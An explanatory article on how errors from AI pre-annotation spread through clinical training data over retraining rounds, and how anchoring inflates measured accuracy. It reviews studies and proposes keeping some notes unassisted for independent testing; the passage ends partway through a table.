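Annotators' corrections can improve a model, but the errors they don't correct also enter the training data, where those errors look like human decisions. Whether the next model is better or worse depends on how many errors annotators catch and how many new ones training adds.

### The error rate from one round to the next

Suppose a hospital's model pre-annotates a batch of notes, annotators correct the labels, and the hospital trains the next model on the result. It then repeats the process with new notes. Let e be the share of the current model's labels that are wrong and d the share of those errors that annotators correct. Uncorrected errors then make up (1 − d)e of the training labels. If the next model reproduces them, and training adds further errors at a rate of g, then

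next error = g + (1 − d)e

The added errors might come from rare phrasings that the model fails to learn, or from correct labels that annotators change by mistake. The error rate stops changing when annotators remove as many errors as training adds, which happens at e = g/d. The table uses invented values of 15% for the starting error rate and 2 percentage points for g.

| Round | Annotators correct half of the errors | Annotators correct a tenth of the errors |
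|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| Eventually | 4.0% | 20.0% |

With these values, the next model improves if annotators catch more than 0.02/0.15, or 13%, of the errors, which is a low threshold. The median participant in Levy and colleagues' experiment corrected 83% of the wrong labels, and even the readers of fetal ultrasounds, who adopted most of the AI's mistakes, rejected 24% of its false alarms. But the threshold rises with g. If training added 5 percentage points of error per round and annotators caught 24% of the errors, the error rate would climb from 15% towards 21%.

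### What breaks the formula

The formula uses one value of d for all errors, although some are much easier to spot than others. Suppose that 10 of the 15 points of error are of a kind that annotators correct 70% of the time, and the other 5 are of a kind they correct only 10% of the time. Training adds one point of each kind. In the first round, annotators correct half of all errors and the error rate falls to 9.5%, as in the middle column of the table.

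The error rate falls to a low of 8.0% in the third round, then climbs towards 11.4% because most of the remaining errors are hard to spot. By the third round, annotators catch only 22% of the errors, although they work just as carefully as before. A project that stopped measuring after two or three successful rounds would miss the later rise.

The formula also assumes that the next model reproduces every error in its training labels. This is roughly true of consistent errors. If annotators always leave back-pain scores marked as the severity of chest pain, the next model can learn that mistake as a rule. Scattered slips are less harmful, since a model trained on 95 correct labels and five unrelated mistakes will probably learn the pattern in the correct labels. A model's errors tend to be consistent, so they are more likely to reappear in the next model than the same number of random human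 slips.

The formula also assumes that each model learns only from the latest batch of labels, but a project that also trains on its original unassisted labels dilutes the errors. The hospital might switch to a better base model, which would change g and could remove some old errors altogether. The value of d may also drift, for example if annotators check less carefully after a long run of good suggestions.

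### How a missing span becomes a negative example

A model trained to mark spans also learns from the unmarked text. *Rethinking Negative Sampling for Handling Missing Entity Annotations* (2021) describes the standard method for finding names and terms in text. The training program labels every unmarked span "O", meaning it contains nothing of interest, and penalises the model for marking it.

In the chest-pain note, "Worse on the stairs" would be labelled "O" if the annotator failed to mark it as provocation. Suppose the next model gives provocation a probability of 0.3 and "O" the remaining 0.7. Training would reduce the penalty by pushing the 0.3 towards zero, so the missing annotation would make the model less likely to label the phrase correctly.

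*Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) tested the effect of missing labels by deleting labels at random from well-annotated datasets. The deletions harmed the models by leaving fewer correct examples to learn from and by turning the unlabeled entities into false negatives, which seriously misled the models. The paper's remedy is to use only a small random sample of the unlabeled spans as negatives in training. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible spans, so if the program picks seven as negatives, a missed entity has only about a 1 in 30 chance of being included.

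Random deletion probably harms a model less than real omissions do. It usually leaves other mentions of the same term labeled, whereas clinicians using pre-annotation tend to miss what the software missed, so a phrase could go unlabeled throughout the dataset. Sampling would then prevent most of the false lessons but could not supply the missing examples. A language model that writes out its answers faces the same problem, because a training answer that omits a label such as "provocation" teaches it to leave that label empty.

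People also miss things when they work without a model's help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled over 10,000 pieces of text for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. These figures come from a subset chosen for disagreements with a language model, so recall was probably higher in the full collection. Even so, a model trained on unassisted labels can also learn false negatives, although the annotators' omissions are less likely to match those of a suggesting model.

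### Rechecking only what the model found

A project may knowingly accept a model's omissions to save time. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for randomised trials of cancer treatments that involved genetic or molecular markers. GPT-3.5 screened the titles and abstracts of 1,800 articles and marked 274 as relevant. People checked those 274 and accepted the model's rejection of the other 1,526 without reading them.

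The researchers then had people review a random sample of 300 articles in full.

| | GPT-3.5 alone | After people checked its positives |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found | 23 | 23 |
| Relevant articles missed | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant articles included | 28 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

People corrected 28 of the 30 errors, so d was 0.93 overall, but it was 1 for irrelevant articles and 0 for missed ones. When d is 0, g/d has no finite value, and under the formula missed articles accumulate in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover these articles and therefore depends on very high recall from the start. The sample had only 25 relevant articles, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

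They also trained one copy of a smaller language model, BioBERT, on the checked labels and another on GPT-3.5's unchecked labels, then tested both on 200 articles that people had labelled. The copy trained on checked labels had better precision and F1 but slightly lower recall. They suggest that its recall was lower because the checked data had a smaller share of positive examples. Checking improved the training data but did not recover the relevant articles that GPT-3.5 had rejected.

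The checked labels would be misleading as test data. They contain no relevant article that GPT-3.5 missed, so scoring GPT-3.5 against them would give a recall of 23 out of 23, or 100%.

### Scoring a model against its own corrected output

The same thing can happen to any score. If a project uses a model's corrected output as its reference labels, the model and the reference differ only where an annotator changed something. Provided that annotators never spoil a correct label,

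measured error = d × e

When annotators make test labels by correcting a model's output, the model scores higher if they check less carefully. If a model is 85% accurate and annotators correct a tenth of its errors, its measured error rate is 0.1 × 15%, or 1.5%, so it scores 98.5%. If they correct half, it scores 92.5%, and if they correct none, it scores 100%.

This can hide a decline in accuracy. In the right-hand column of the first table, the true error rate rises from 15% to 20%. If the hospital tested each model against its own corrected output, the measured error rate would rise only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

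It can also lead a project to choose the wrong model. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and a second model is 90% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. With only a tenth of the first model's errors corrected, 13.5% of the reference labels are wrong. The second model matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.865 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.79

The better model scores 79% and the worse one 98.5%. Dividing the first model's measured error by d, the fraction of its errors that annotators corrected, would give its true error. But the project cannot calculate d from the corrected labels alone, because it cannot tell from them how many errors the annotators missed.

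### How much assisted labels raised scores in practice

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in their experiment on the New York vaccination conversations. They report 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations in the published abstract, but 410 annotators in another version of the paper. They repeated part of the experiment with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

Each crowdworker took part in only one condition. Some saw GPT-4's labels as text, some saw them already highlighted, and some saw them as text with a statement that they came from AI. Another group saw labels from Llama 3.1, a model with publicly available weights.

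The suggestions did not save time. Crowdworkers averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, and 91 seconds with Llama's. The extra time may be because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the check questions about as often as the unassisted group.

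When crowdworkers worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they saw its suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase.

The researchers then scored each model twice, first against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and then against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions as text.

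| Model and label | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average of 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1, average of 20 labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, trust and relationships with community organisations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the change in reference labels. Some of the increase may be legitimate, if the suggestions helped people notice themes they had missed. But the largest increases were for labels where people and the model had disagreed most, and a team with only the assisted labels could not have discovered that disagreement. The increase might be smaller for clinicians labelling clear-cut facts.

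Labels from a different model don't solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against people working alone. The two models evidently shared some readings that people did not. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, similarly argues that when one language model grades another with similar biases or training data, the grade partly measures how much an answer sounds like a language model's, and that a better grader does not remove the problem.

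### Earlier research on feedback loops in clinical prediction

Researchers studied similar loops before language models became common annotation tools. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated one using real records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a clinician who trusts it switches the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. To simulate this, the researchers changed these patients' labels from survival to death and retrained the model on them.

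Researchers started one model with a false positive rate of 20%. When clinicians always followed it, the rate kept rising with each update. The model wrongly put more patients above the danger threshold but still ranked patients by risk in nearly the same order. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy that depends only on this ranking, therefore stayed stable. With another type of model, a version trained on the earliest records and never updated outperformed one they regularly retrained.

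Clinicians who followed the model only some of the time slowed the increase. The clinicians' own false positive rate mattered much less than the model's.

In this scenario, the model's error changes what happens to the patient, and nobody can find out what would have happened without the error. Annotation errors are easier to undo. The chest-pain note still contains the words "chronic low back pain", so another reader can find and fix the wrong severity label.

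Such errors are hard to find automatically. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested three methods for detecting wrong labels. On an income dataset, all three did better than chance at finding random errors but had more trouble with errors that came from the model. On a credit-risk dataset, none did better than chance at finding the model's errors. This is probably because a model's errors fit the patterns it has learned, so they don't look out of place.

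The 2022 simulations also suggest that human correction helps. A model with a 20% false positive rate and half its errors corrected at random deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections. Real annotators do not correct errors at random, so their corrections may help less. When the researchers retrained models frequently, this caused significant extra harm only if they discarded older records.

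### When models label the training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a loop closer to annotation. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the next model trains on everything gathered so far. The quantity of interest is a bias, such as the share of people in photographs that a model labels as women. If training moves this share away from that of the training data by at most δ, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total drift from the human labels can never exceed

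δ × (m + k)/m

This bound has the same form as g/d. The error added in training, δ, replaces g, and the fraction of new labels that come from people, m/(m + k), replaces d, the share of errors corrected. The drift is at most 2δ if people supply half of the new labels, and at most 5δ if they supply a fifth.

The two researchers ran simulated loops on existing datasets. In one, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.3 points when people supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing, so accuracy can rise while bias grows.

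The second dataset contained photographs of people doing activities, and most of the people shown doing them were women. About 70% of the labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when people supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied a fifth. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula gives no useful guarantee.

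The bias grows partly because a model that always gives its most likely answer drops the minority's answer. Suppose that, for notes like the one about chest pain, 60% of annotators would mark the first time as the onset and 40% would mark the time when the pain returned. A model trained on their labels might choose the first time in every note. If annotators accept its suggestions, the next model's training labels won't include the minority's reading. Models that choose answers in proportion to their probability are more stable. When GPT-2 searched for its most likely text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled its words.

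### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the most extreme clinical test, reported in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. They then trained each new generation on the previous generation's reports on the same X-rays, without any human involvement. Over four generations, the share of reports that stated there were no acute findings when the patient had a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

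As in annotation, the source material stayed real while the model's output replaced human output. But nobody corrected the reports, so d was 0, and no original reports remained in the later training data. The increase averages nearly 7 points per generation, over three times the g used in the first table. In another experiment, models learned only from text. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. Mixing in real reports reduced the damage, but adding more generated ones did not prevent it.

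The exact figures need caution because two of them seem hard to reconcile. The paper reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but elsewhere that the model came to report collapsed lungs in 95% of all images. Physicians edited 100 discharge summaries for the study, but the researchers used the edits only to measure the summaries' quality, not for training. The study therefore cannot show how much correction would be enough to stop the decline.

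*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies correction in theory, using linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. An imperfect checker filters a model's output before the next round of training. The paper identifies conditions under which this filtering improves the model in the short term, even if the checker is biased. The checker discards bad examples, whereas an annotator can also correct a wrong label.

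Evidence from working hospital systems is scarcer. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration in ward patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They observed what clinicians thought and did in response to 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic values for simulated retraining. Each simulated retraining changed the area under the curve by less than 2%, but the changes accumulated.

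The cause in this case was the model's success. A correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, and the patient's record then makes the alert look like a false alarm. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used real data from a London hospital to show that ignoring existing warning systems when evaluating new models can also produce paradoxical results. Both studies confirm that a system in use can affect the data for its successors, but neither measured annotators copying a model's mistakes.

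No published study appears to have followed clinical annotation through several rounds of model suggestions, corrected labels and retraining, with an independent test after each round. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, an October 2026 review by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, describes bias amplification through medical datasets as a conceptual relationship not yet established empirically. Experimental evidence exists for the separate steps, but how quickly errors would build up in a real project is unknown.

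### The European Union's rule

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A diagnostic device that kept learning from clinicians' corrections could fall under this rule, but software that only labels records for research probably would not. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

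## Designs that keep human judgement independent, and tests for anchoring

To find out how far a model's errors have spread, a project needs some labels that the model has not influenced. It can get them by controlling what annotators see and when. The table shows four designs, with the onset in the chest-pain note as the example.

| Design | What the annotator sees | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The note alone, then the model's "about an hour before arrival" after recording an answer | At least as much as unassisted work |
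| Two conflicting answers | "Around 6 this morning" from one model and "about an hour before arrival" from another | Only for labels on which the models disagree |
| Evidence without a label | The sentence about when the pain started and came back, with no suggested answer | Unknown, probably between assisted and unassisted work |
| Selective review | The model's suggestion, but only for selected labels or notes | Depends on the share selected |

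### Judging before the model's answer appears

*WhoSaidIt* hid the model's output until annotators had recorded their own judgement. This keeps the first label independent of the model's answer for that text, and comparing the two afterwards can still catch oversights. For example, the model identified "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which people had missed in an earlier round of annotation.

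This design saves no reading time, because annotators do the whole task before they get any help. The team limited the work by re-annotating only part of its data, choosing about two texts where a model disagreed with the existing label for every one where it agreed. One person annotated each language. A senior expert then checked random items and some of the disagreements with the model, and changed a label only when the evidence against it was clear. This rule made it harder for the model's answer to replace the annotator's first judgement.

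The model could still influence the labels through the senior expert, who saw its output, and through the guidelines. Experts wrote the guidelines from patterns that GPT-4o had helped to find, so an annotator who had never seen the model's answer for a text might still apply a rule the model had suggested. People can at least read and dispute a written rule. The team did not test whether delaying the model's output reduced anchoring.

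A clinical project that uses this design should store the first label separately from the final one. Suppose an annotator records "around 6 this morning", sees the model's answer and switches to "about an hour before arrival". Software that keeps only the final label discards the annotator's independent judgement. Storing both labels also lets the project calculate how often wrong suggestions overturn correct judgements.

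### Showing two conflicting answers

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a method in which people review only the cases where models disagree. Two models from different companies extract the same information. The software accepts matching answers without review. If the answers differ, a person looks at the source and both answers. A second pair of models and a second reviewer repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any remaining differences.

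Yi tested the method on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. On a test page with 380 fields, one reviewer had to settle 70 and the other 100, and the final reviewer corrected 16. The single models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. The rates were 3.0% and 0.8% after one round of human review, and the rate was 0.3% after the final review. The improvement is large, but it comes from one page, and the final reviewer had also been one of the first two.

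Yi argues that two conflicting answers cause less anchoring than a single suggestion, but did not test this. One error that survived review suggests that anchoring can still occur. The surname "Taibout" was split by a hyphen at the end of a line, and one pair of models read it as "Taitbout" and "Taihout". Both readings were wrong, and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". The print was hard to read, so the reviewer might have made the same mistake without seeing the models' answers.

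The other pair of models had both read "Taitbout", so the software accepted that answer without showing it to anyone. The method depends on models rarely making the same mistake, and Yi recommends checking a random sample of the accepted fields to see whether this holds. In a larger collection of 13,595 fields, a check of 60 accepted fields found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean more than 500 wrong fields among those the models agreed on. Yi had also removed the columns of text on which the models agreed least, so the collection was easier than the directories as a whole.

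Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem in clinical notes than in printed directories. Two models can easily make the same mistake about the chest-pain note, because 7/10 is the only pain score in it. If both mark 7/10 as the severity of the chest pain, no reviewer sees the mistake.

### Showing evidence without a label

Software could also highlight the sentence that begins "Started around 6 this morning" and prompt the annotator to enter the onset time without suggesting one. No published annotation study appears to have tested this design, so its effects on speed and accuracy are unknown.

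Highlighting passages would not remove the model's influence, because the model chooses them. Highlighting only "about an hour before arrival" effectively shows the annotator the model's answer. If the sentence about back pain is highlighted when the annotator has to record severity, the annotator may infer that the note contains a relevant score. The annotator could still overlook "Worse on the stairs" if the model never highlighted it. The design seems safest when the software shows long passages and the annotator has to read the whole note anyway, but then it saves little time.

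### Reviewing only selected items

The clearest clinical evidence on selective review comes from CIRCA, a dataset of planned actions, such as follow-up appointments and drug orders, built from 1,185 notes (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026, *Clinical Intent Extraction*). Three language models labelled each action. The software accepted the labels when all three models agreed on five key fields, which happened for 2,613 of the 10,011 actions (26%), and marked the rest for human review.

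A reviewer then checked 450 of the accepted actions and 1,651 of those on which the models had disagreed. The reviewer's decision matched the models' label for 88.4% of the accepted actions and 60.4% of the others, so disagreement between models helps locate errors. But if the rate for the checked accepted actions holds for all 2,613, about 300 of them have a wrong label. The project team would not have known this without checking some of them.

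The true error rate could be higher, because anchoring may have inflated the 88.4% figure. The reviewer, a computer science student, saw each passage with the model's label already filled in and about 160 characters of text on either side. A second annotator relabelled 211 actions without seeing the models' labels or the first reviewer's. Kappa between the two annotators ranged from 0.76 for the type of action to 0.58 for how binding the request was, so a different reviewer might also have found a different error rate.

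The models' agreement was most misleading for the timing of actions. All three models agreed on the timing about 90% of the time, but a check of 300 actions found that only 45% of the timings were right. The models tended to fill in a time when the note gave none. Agreement on timing did not affect which actions were reviewed, but a rule that relied on it would have approved many of these mistakes.

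Apartsin and Aperstein also looked for actions missing from the dataset. An annotator marked every planned action in 24 notes without seeing any earlier labels and found 330. Of these, 3.6% were missing from the candidates, which came from the three models and five older datasets. The sample is small, but only annotation from scratch can measure this kind of omission.

A project can also use the model's confidence to select items for review. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained four models to mark different kinds of findings and anatomy in chest X-ray reports. Their software accepts a report if at least 90% or 95% of the suggested spans pass a confidence threshold, and otherwise sends it to an expert. It could accept 55% to 90% of reports, with a match score (correct spans divided by the total of correct, false and missed spans) of 0.86 to 0.92.

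Sending only some reports to experts saves considerable time, since an expert needs one to three minutes per report, but the remaining errors are in reports that no expert sees. A span that the model never suggests has no confidence score, so an omission cannot by itself trigger a review. A project that selects reports by confidence or disagreement therefore needs to check a random sample of everything the software accepts, and at least some of those checks should start from a note without the model's suggestions.

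### Why a warning is not enough

It would take much less work to show every annotator the suggestions and warn them about anchoring. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested this with six education policy analysts, who labelled passages from 12 school improvement plans with 13 topics. Each analyst labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical of them.

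| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by 18.8 points, and the warning reduced that rise by only 2.0 points. The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, so there is no sign that it made them read more carefully. However, they always did the warned plans last, so practice may explain their speed.

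An earlier stage of the experiment, in which pairs of analysts listed topics for another 11 plans, gave a similar result. The pair without suggestions listed 15 topics, 4 of them also on the model's list. The pair with suggestions listed 8, with 3 on the model's list, and the warned pair listed 11, with 7 on the model's list. Two people per group are too few to show that the warning backfired, but it clearly did not stop the warned pair from listing the model's topics.

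Akter and colleagues also found no significant difference between conditions in how often analysts used any of the 13 topics, and concluded that the analysts were not relying too heavily on the model. The test can't establish this because it compared only how often each topic appeared overall, not whether analysts assigned it to the same passages. An analyst who follows the model in removing "attendance" from one passage and adding it to another changes two labels but not the total. The estimates were also too uncertain to rule out moderate differences in frequency.

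Neither the notice of AI origin in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment nor the confidence flags in Levy and colleagues' experiment made much difference. A warning takes almost no effort to add and may help some people, but a project should not count warned annotators' labels as independent.

### Testing whether annotators follow the model

The simplest test is to withhold suggestions on a random sample of documents and compare how often annotators match the model with and without them. The model still processes these documents, but the software hides its output. The sample should be random because unusually difficult notes would lower agreement with the model even if suggestions had no effect. Annotators should use the same software for both kinds of document and label them in mixed order. Otherwise, practice, fatigue or the interface could explain any difference.

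Telling whether a rise in agreement is harmful also requires knowing which suggestions were right. A senior clinician could label the documents without seeing the model's output, or judge the annotator's and the model's answers without knowing which was which. The table gives an invented example in which 85% of the model's labels are right.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model when it is right | 80% | 95% |
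| Matches the model when it is wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Matches the model overall | 70% | 87% |

Most of the overall 17-point rise comes from annotators accepting correct labels they would otherwise have missed or got wrong. They also make four times as many of the model's mistakes. A researcher who wants the most accurate labels might accept this tradeoff, but it is riskier for a team that plans to retrain the model.

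Planted errors, like those in Levy and colleagues' experiment, test directly whether annotators catch mistakes, and no expert has to decide which suggestions are wrong. The project team changes a small number of suggestions, records the changes, and counts how many of these errors the annotators leave uncorrected. The planted errors should include false spans and missing spans as well as wrong labels, since annotators may catch one kind and overlook another. They should also resemble the model's real errors, because absurd labels would make annotators look more careful than they are. Too many planted errors would make annotators unusually suspicious.

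Small tests give imprecise estimates. If annotators keep 10 of 50 planted errors, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. The project also has to correct every surviving error before using the data. It could have other people label the same notes without suggestions to learn whether the suggestion caused a surviving error.

### What the Digital Registrar comparison shows

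*Digital Registrar* included unassisted labels because of the risk of anchoring. The two pathologists who edited the model's drafts for all 893 reports also annotated 196 of the reports, balanced across organs, without the drafts.

With the drafts, the average kappa between them was 0.844 across 41 types of information. The team then compared kappa with and without the drafts for each combination of pathologist, organ and type of information. Across the 93 combinations for which the team could calculate a change, the mean change was +0.015 and the median was 0. Kappa improved in 14 combinations, worsened in 7 and stayed the same in 72.

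The team concluded that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists on the model's output, but this is a broader conclusion than the comparison supports. The result is still somewhat reassuring, especially for pathology reports, which state many of the required facts explicitly. An expert who reads that a tumour is 3 cm wide has little room to be influenced by a draft.

Agreement between two annotators can stay the same while both annotators' labels shift toward the model's. Suppose two annotators label severity in 100 notes, and in 12 of them the model wrongly marks a back-pain score as the severity of chest pain. Without suggestions, both annotators leave severity empty in all 12 and disagree on 10 other notes. With suggestions, both keep the model's score in all 12 and still disagree on the same 10. They agree on 90% of the notes in both cases, but with suggestions each makes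 12 more mistakes by accepting the model's errors.

It is also unclear from the main text what each pathologist's labels were compared with in the 93 agreement comparisons. These are separate for each pathologist, so they do not seem to be simply agreement between the two. If the labels were compared with the final reference labels, the standard was not independent, because the reference labels came from editing the drafts. If they were compared with the model's output, the small change would be much better evidence against anchoring, but the main text gives no agreement with the model for either condition.

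Individual effects may also be larger than the averages. Only 21 combinations changed, with an average net increase of about 0.07 across them, and the increases and decreases partly cancelled out. A balanced sample of 196 reports has only about 20 per organ, too few to detect a moderate effect on one type of information. The split of 14 improvements to 7 declines could easily be due to chance.

The same pathologists also annotated the same reports both ways. If they edited the drafts first and remembered some of their decisions, the two sets of labels would be more alike. The order of the sessions and the interval between them are not clear from the main text. Both pathologists were also authors of the study and knew the system well, so annotators hired only to process reports might behave differently.

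The team could answer the question more directly with its existing data by scoring the model on the 196 reports twice, once against the labels made by editing the drafts and once against those made without them. If the scores were nearly equal, the drafts would have had little net effect on how closely people matched the model. If the model scored much higher against the edited labels, a blinded expert could examine the reports where the labels differed to see whether the drafts had made the pathologists' labels more or less accurate. This would also show how far to trust the reported accuracy of 92.0%, which was measured against the edited labels.

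In a similar but smaller comparison, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025, *Divide, Cache, Conquer*) had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. The annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the task took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the assisted procedure for another 160 texts.

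That decision may have been sensible, particularly if the slight fall includes agreement with the model, as the description suggests. But Langner and colleagues do not say how large the fall was, and with only 40 texts and two people, they could have missed a substantial effect. Their annotators also judged emotions without detailed definitions, so the result is weak evidence about whether clinicians would keep a plainly wrong severity score.

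### A plan for 1,000 notes

A hospital can show annotators suggestions for some notes and have them label the rest unassisted. Suppose it has 1,000 notes and leaves 200 unassisted. At the times from Gallifant and colleagues' trial, 428 seconds per note without suggestions and 242 with them, the labelling would take about 78 hours, compared with 67 if every note were assisted and 119 if none were.

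| Plan | Assisted notes | Unassisted notes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assisted | 1,000 (67.2 hours) | 0 | 67 hours |
| Mixed | 800 (53.8 hours) | 200 (23.8 hours) | 78 hours |
| All unassisted | 0 | 1,000 (118.9 hours) | 119 hours |

The mixed plan takes about 10 hours longer than full assistance and about 41 hours less than no assistance. These estimates are rough because the trial compared an annotation application with a spreadsheet.

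#### Choosing and labelling the 200 notes

The hospital should choose the 200 notes at random before annotation begins. If it needs reliable results for a small clinic or a rare condition, it can choose more notes from that group, as long as it records each note's chance of selection. It should also keep all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set. Notes often repeat earlier text, so a model could otherwise score well by recognising a patient from its training data.

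Each annotator should receive both assisted and unassisted notes. Once an unassisted note is open, the software should show no sign of the model's answer, including highlights, confidence scores and counts of suggested spans. Annotators should also be unable to look up the suggestions for an earlier note about the same patient.

The unassisted labels will contain mistakes too. Having a second person independently label all 200 would add 23.8 hours, bringing the total to about 101 hours. Having that person label only 50 would add about 6 hours and still give an estimate of how often people agree when neither has seen the model's answers. Any clinician who settles disagreements should do so before seeing the model's output.

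#### Keeping the notes for testing

The hospital should not use the 200 notes to train the model, write worked examples or revise the prompt. It could use 100 notes to choose between versions and the other 100 to measure the final result, to avoid rewarding a version that was just lucky.

Even 200 notes give only moderate precision. If the model is right on 90% of them for a yes-or-no label, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of that figure, or about 6 points with 100 notes. A rare label may appear in only a few of the notes, and the hospital would then need to find more examples, again recording how it selected them.

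The hospital can also use the same notes to test for anchoring. If annotators match the model on 70% of the unassisted notes and 87% of the assisted ones, the difference is too large to be chance. A difference of less than about 7 points could be chance, at least for one label per note. To learn whether any extra agreement is harmful, the hospital could plant around 50 errors among the 800 assisted notes and afterwards remove any that remain.

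#### Recording where each label came from

For every label, the software should save what the model suggested and whether the annotator accepted, edited, deleted or added the label, or worked without suggestions. It should also save the versions of the model and guidelines, because the same label may mean something different after either changes.

CIRCA, for example, marks each action as confirmed or corrected by a person, accepted by the software from a group that people had sampled, or not inspected by anyone. Users of the data can then train on all the labels but test only on the reviewed ones. The hospital also needs to mark whether the reviewer had already seen the model's answer, because a reviewed label in CIRCA may come from someone who had.

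These records let the hospital correct mistakes later. If it discovers that its first model treated any score out of ten as the severity of chest pain, it can find the accepted severity labels that came from that model and recheck them. Without the records, it might have to recheck all the severity labels.

#### Deciding when to stop retraining

The hospital should set its stopping rule before it sees any results. A reasonable rule would be to adopt a new model only if it scores better than the current one on the unassisted notes and recall doesn't fall by more than 5 points for any important label. If two versions in a row fail, the hospital would stop retraining and look for the cause.

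A rise in overall accuracy can hide losses on rare labels, so it should not override a fall in recall. For a label with few examples, however, a single missed span may lower recall by 5 points, so someone should look at the errors before rejecting the model. Both models should label the same notes so that neither gets an easier test.

If the hospital annotates more notes, it should have annotators label a random share of each new batch without seeing the model's suggestions. The original 200 notes can show whether a new model performs worse on something that earlier models handled well, but they can't show how it handles a new note template. The new unassisted notes can show this, and also whether annotators follow the suggestions more closely after months of working with them.

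### Correcting an estimate with unassisted labels

A random unassisted sample can also correct statistics calculated from assisted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of possibly biased predictions with a small set of trusted labels. They measure the average error of the predictions on the small set and subtract it from the estimate for the large set:

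corrected estimate = average prediction in the large set − average of (prediction − trusted label) in the small set

Here, the assisted labels serve as the predictions and the unassisted labels as the trusted ones. The method needs both for every note in the small set. The plan above provides only unassisted labels for its 200 notes, so other annotators would also have to label those notes while seeing the suggestions. At 242 seconds per note, this adds 13.4 hours and brings the total to about 91 hours. The hospital could avoid this extra work by using the model's raw suggestions as the predictions, since it already has them for all 1,000 notes.

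Suppose the hospital wants to know what proportion of notes record a severity for chest pain. With suggestions, annotators find one in 400 of the 800 notes, or 50%. On the 200 notes that people labelled both ways, the results are:

| | Unassisted: severity present | Unassisted: severity absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted: severity present | 76 | 22 | 98 |
| Assisted: severity absent | 4 | 98 | 102 |
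| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

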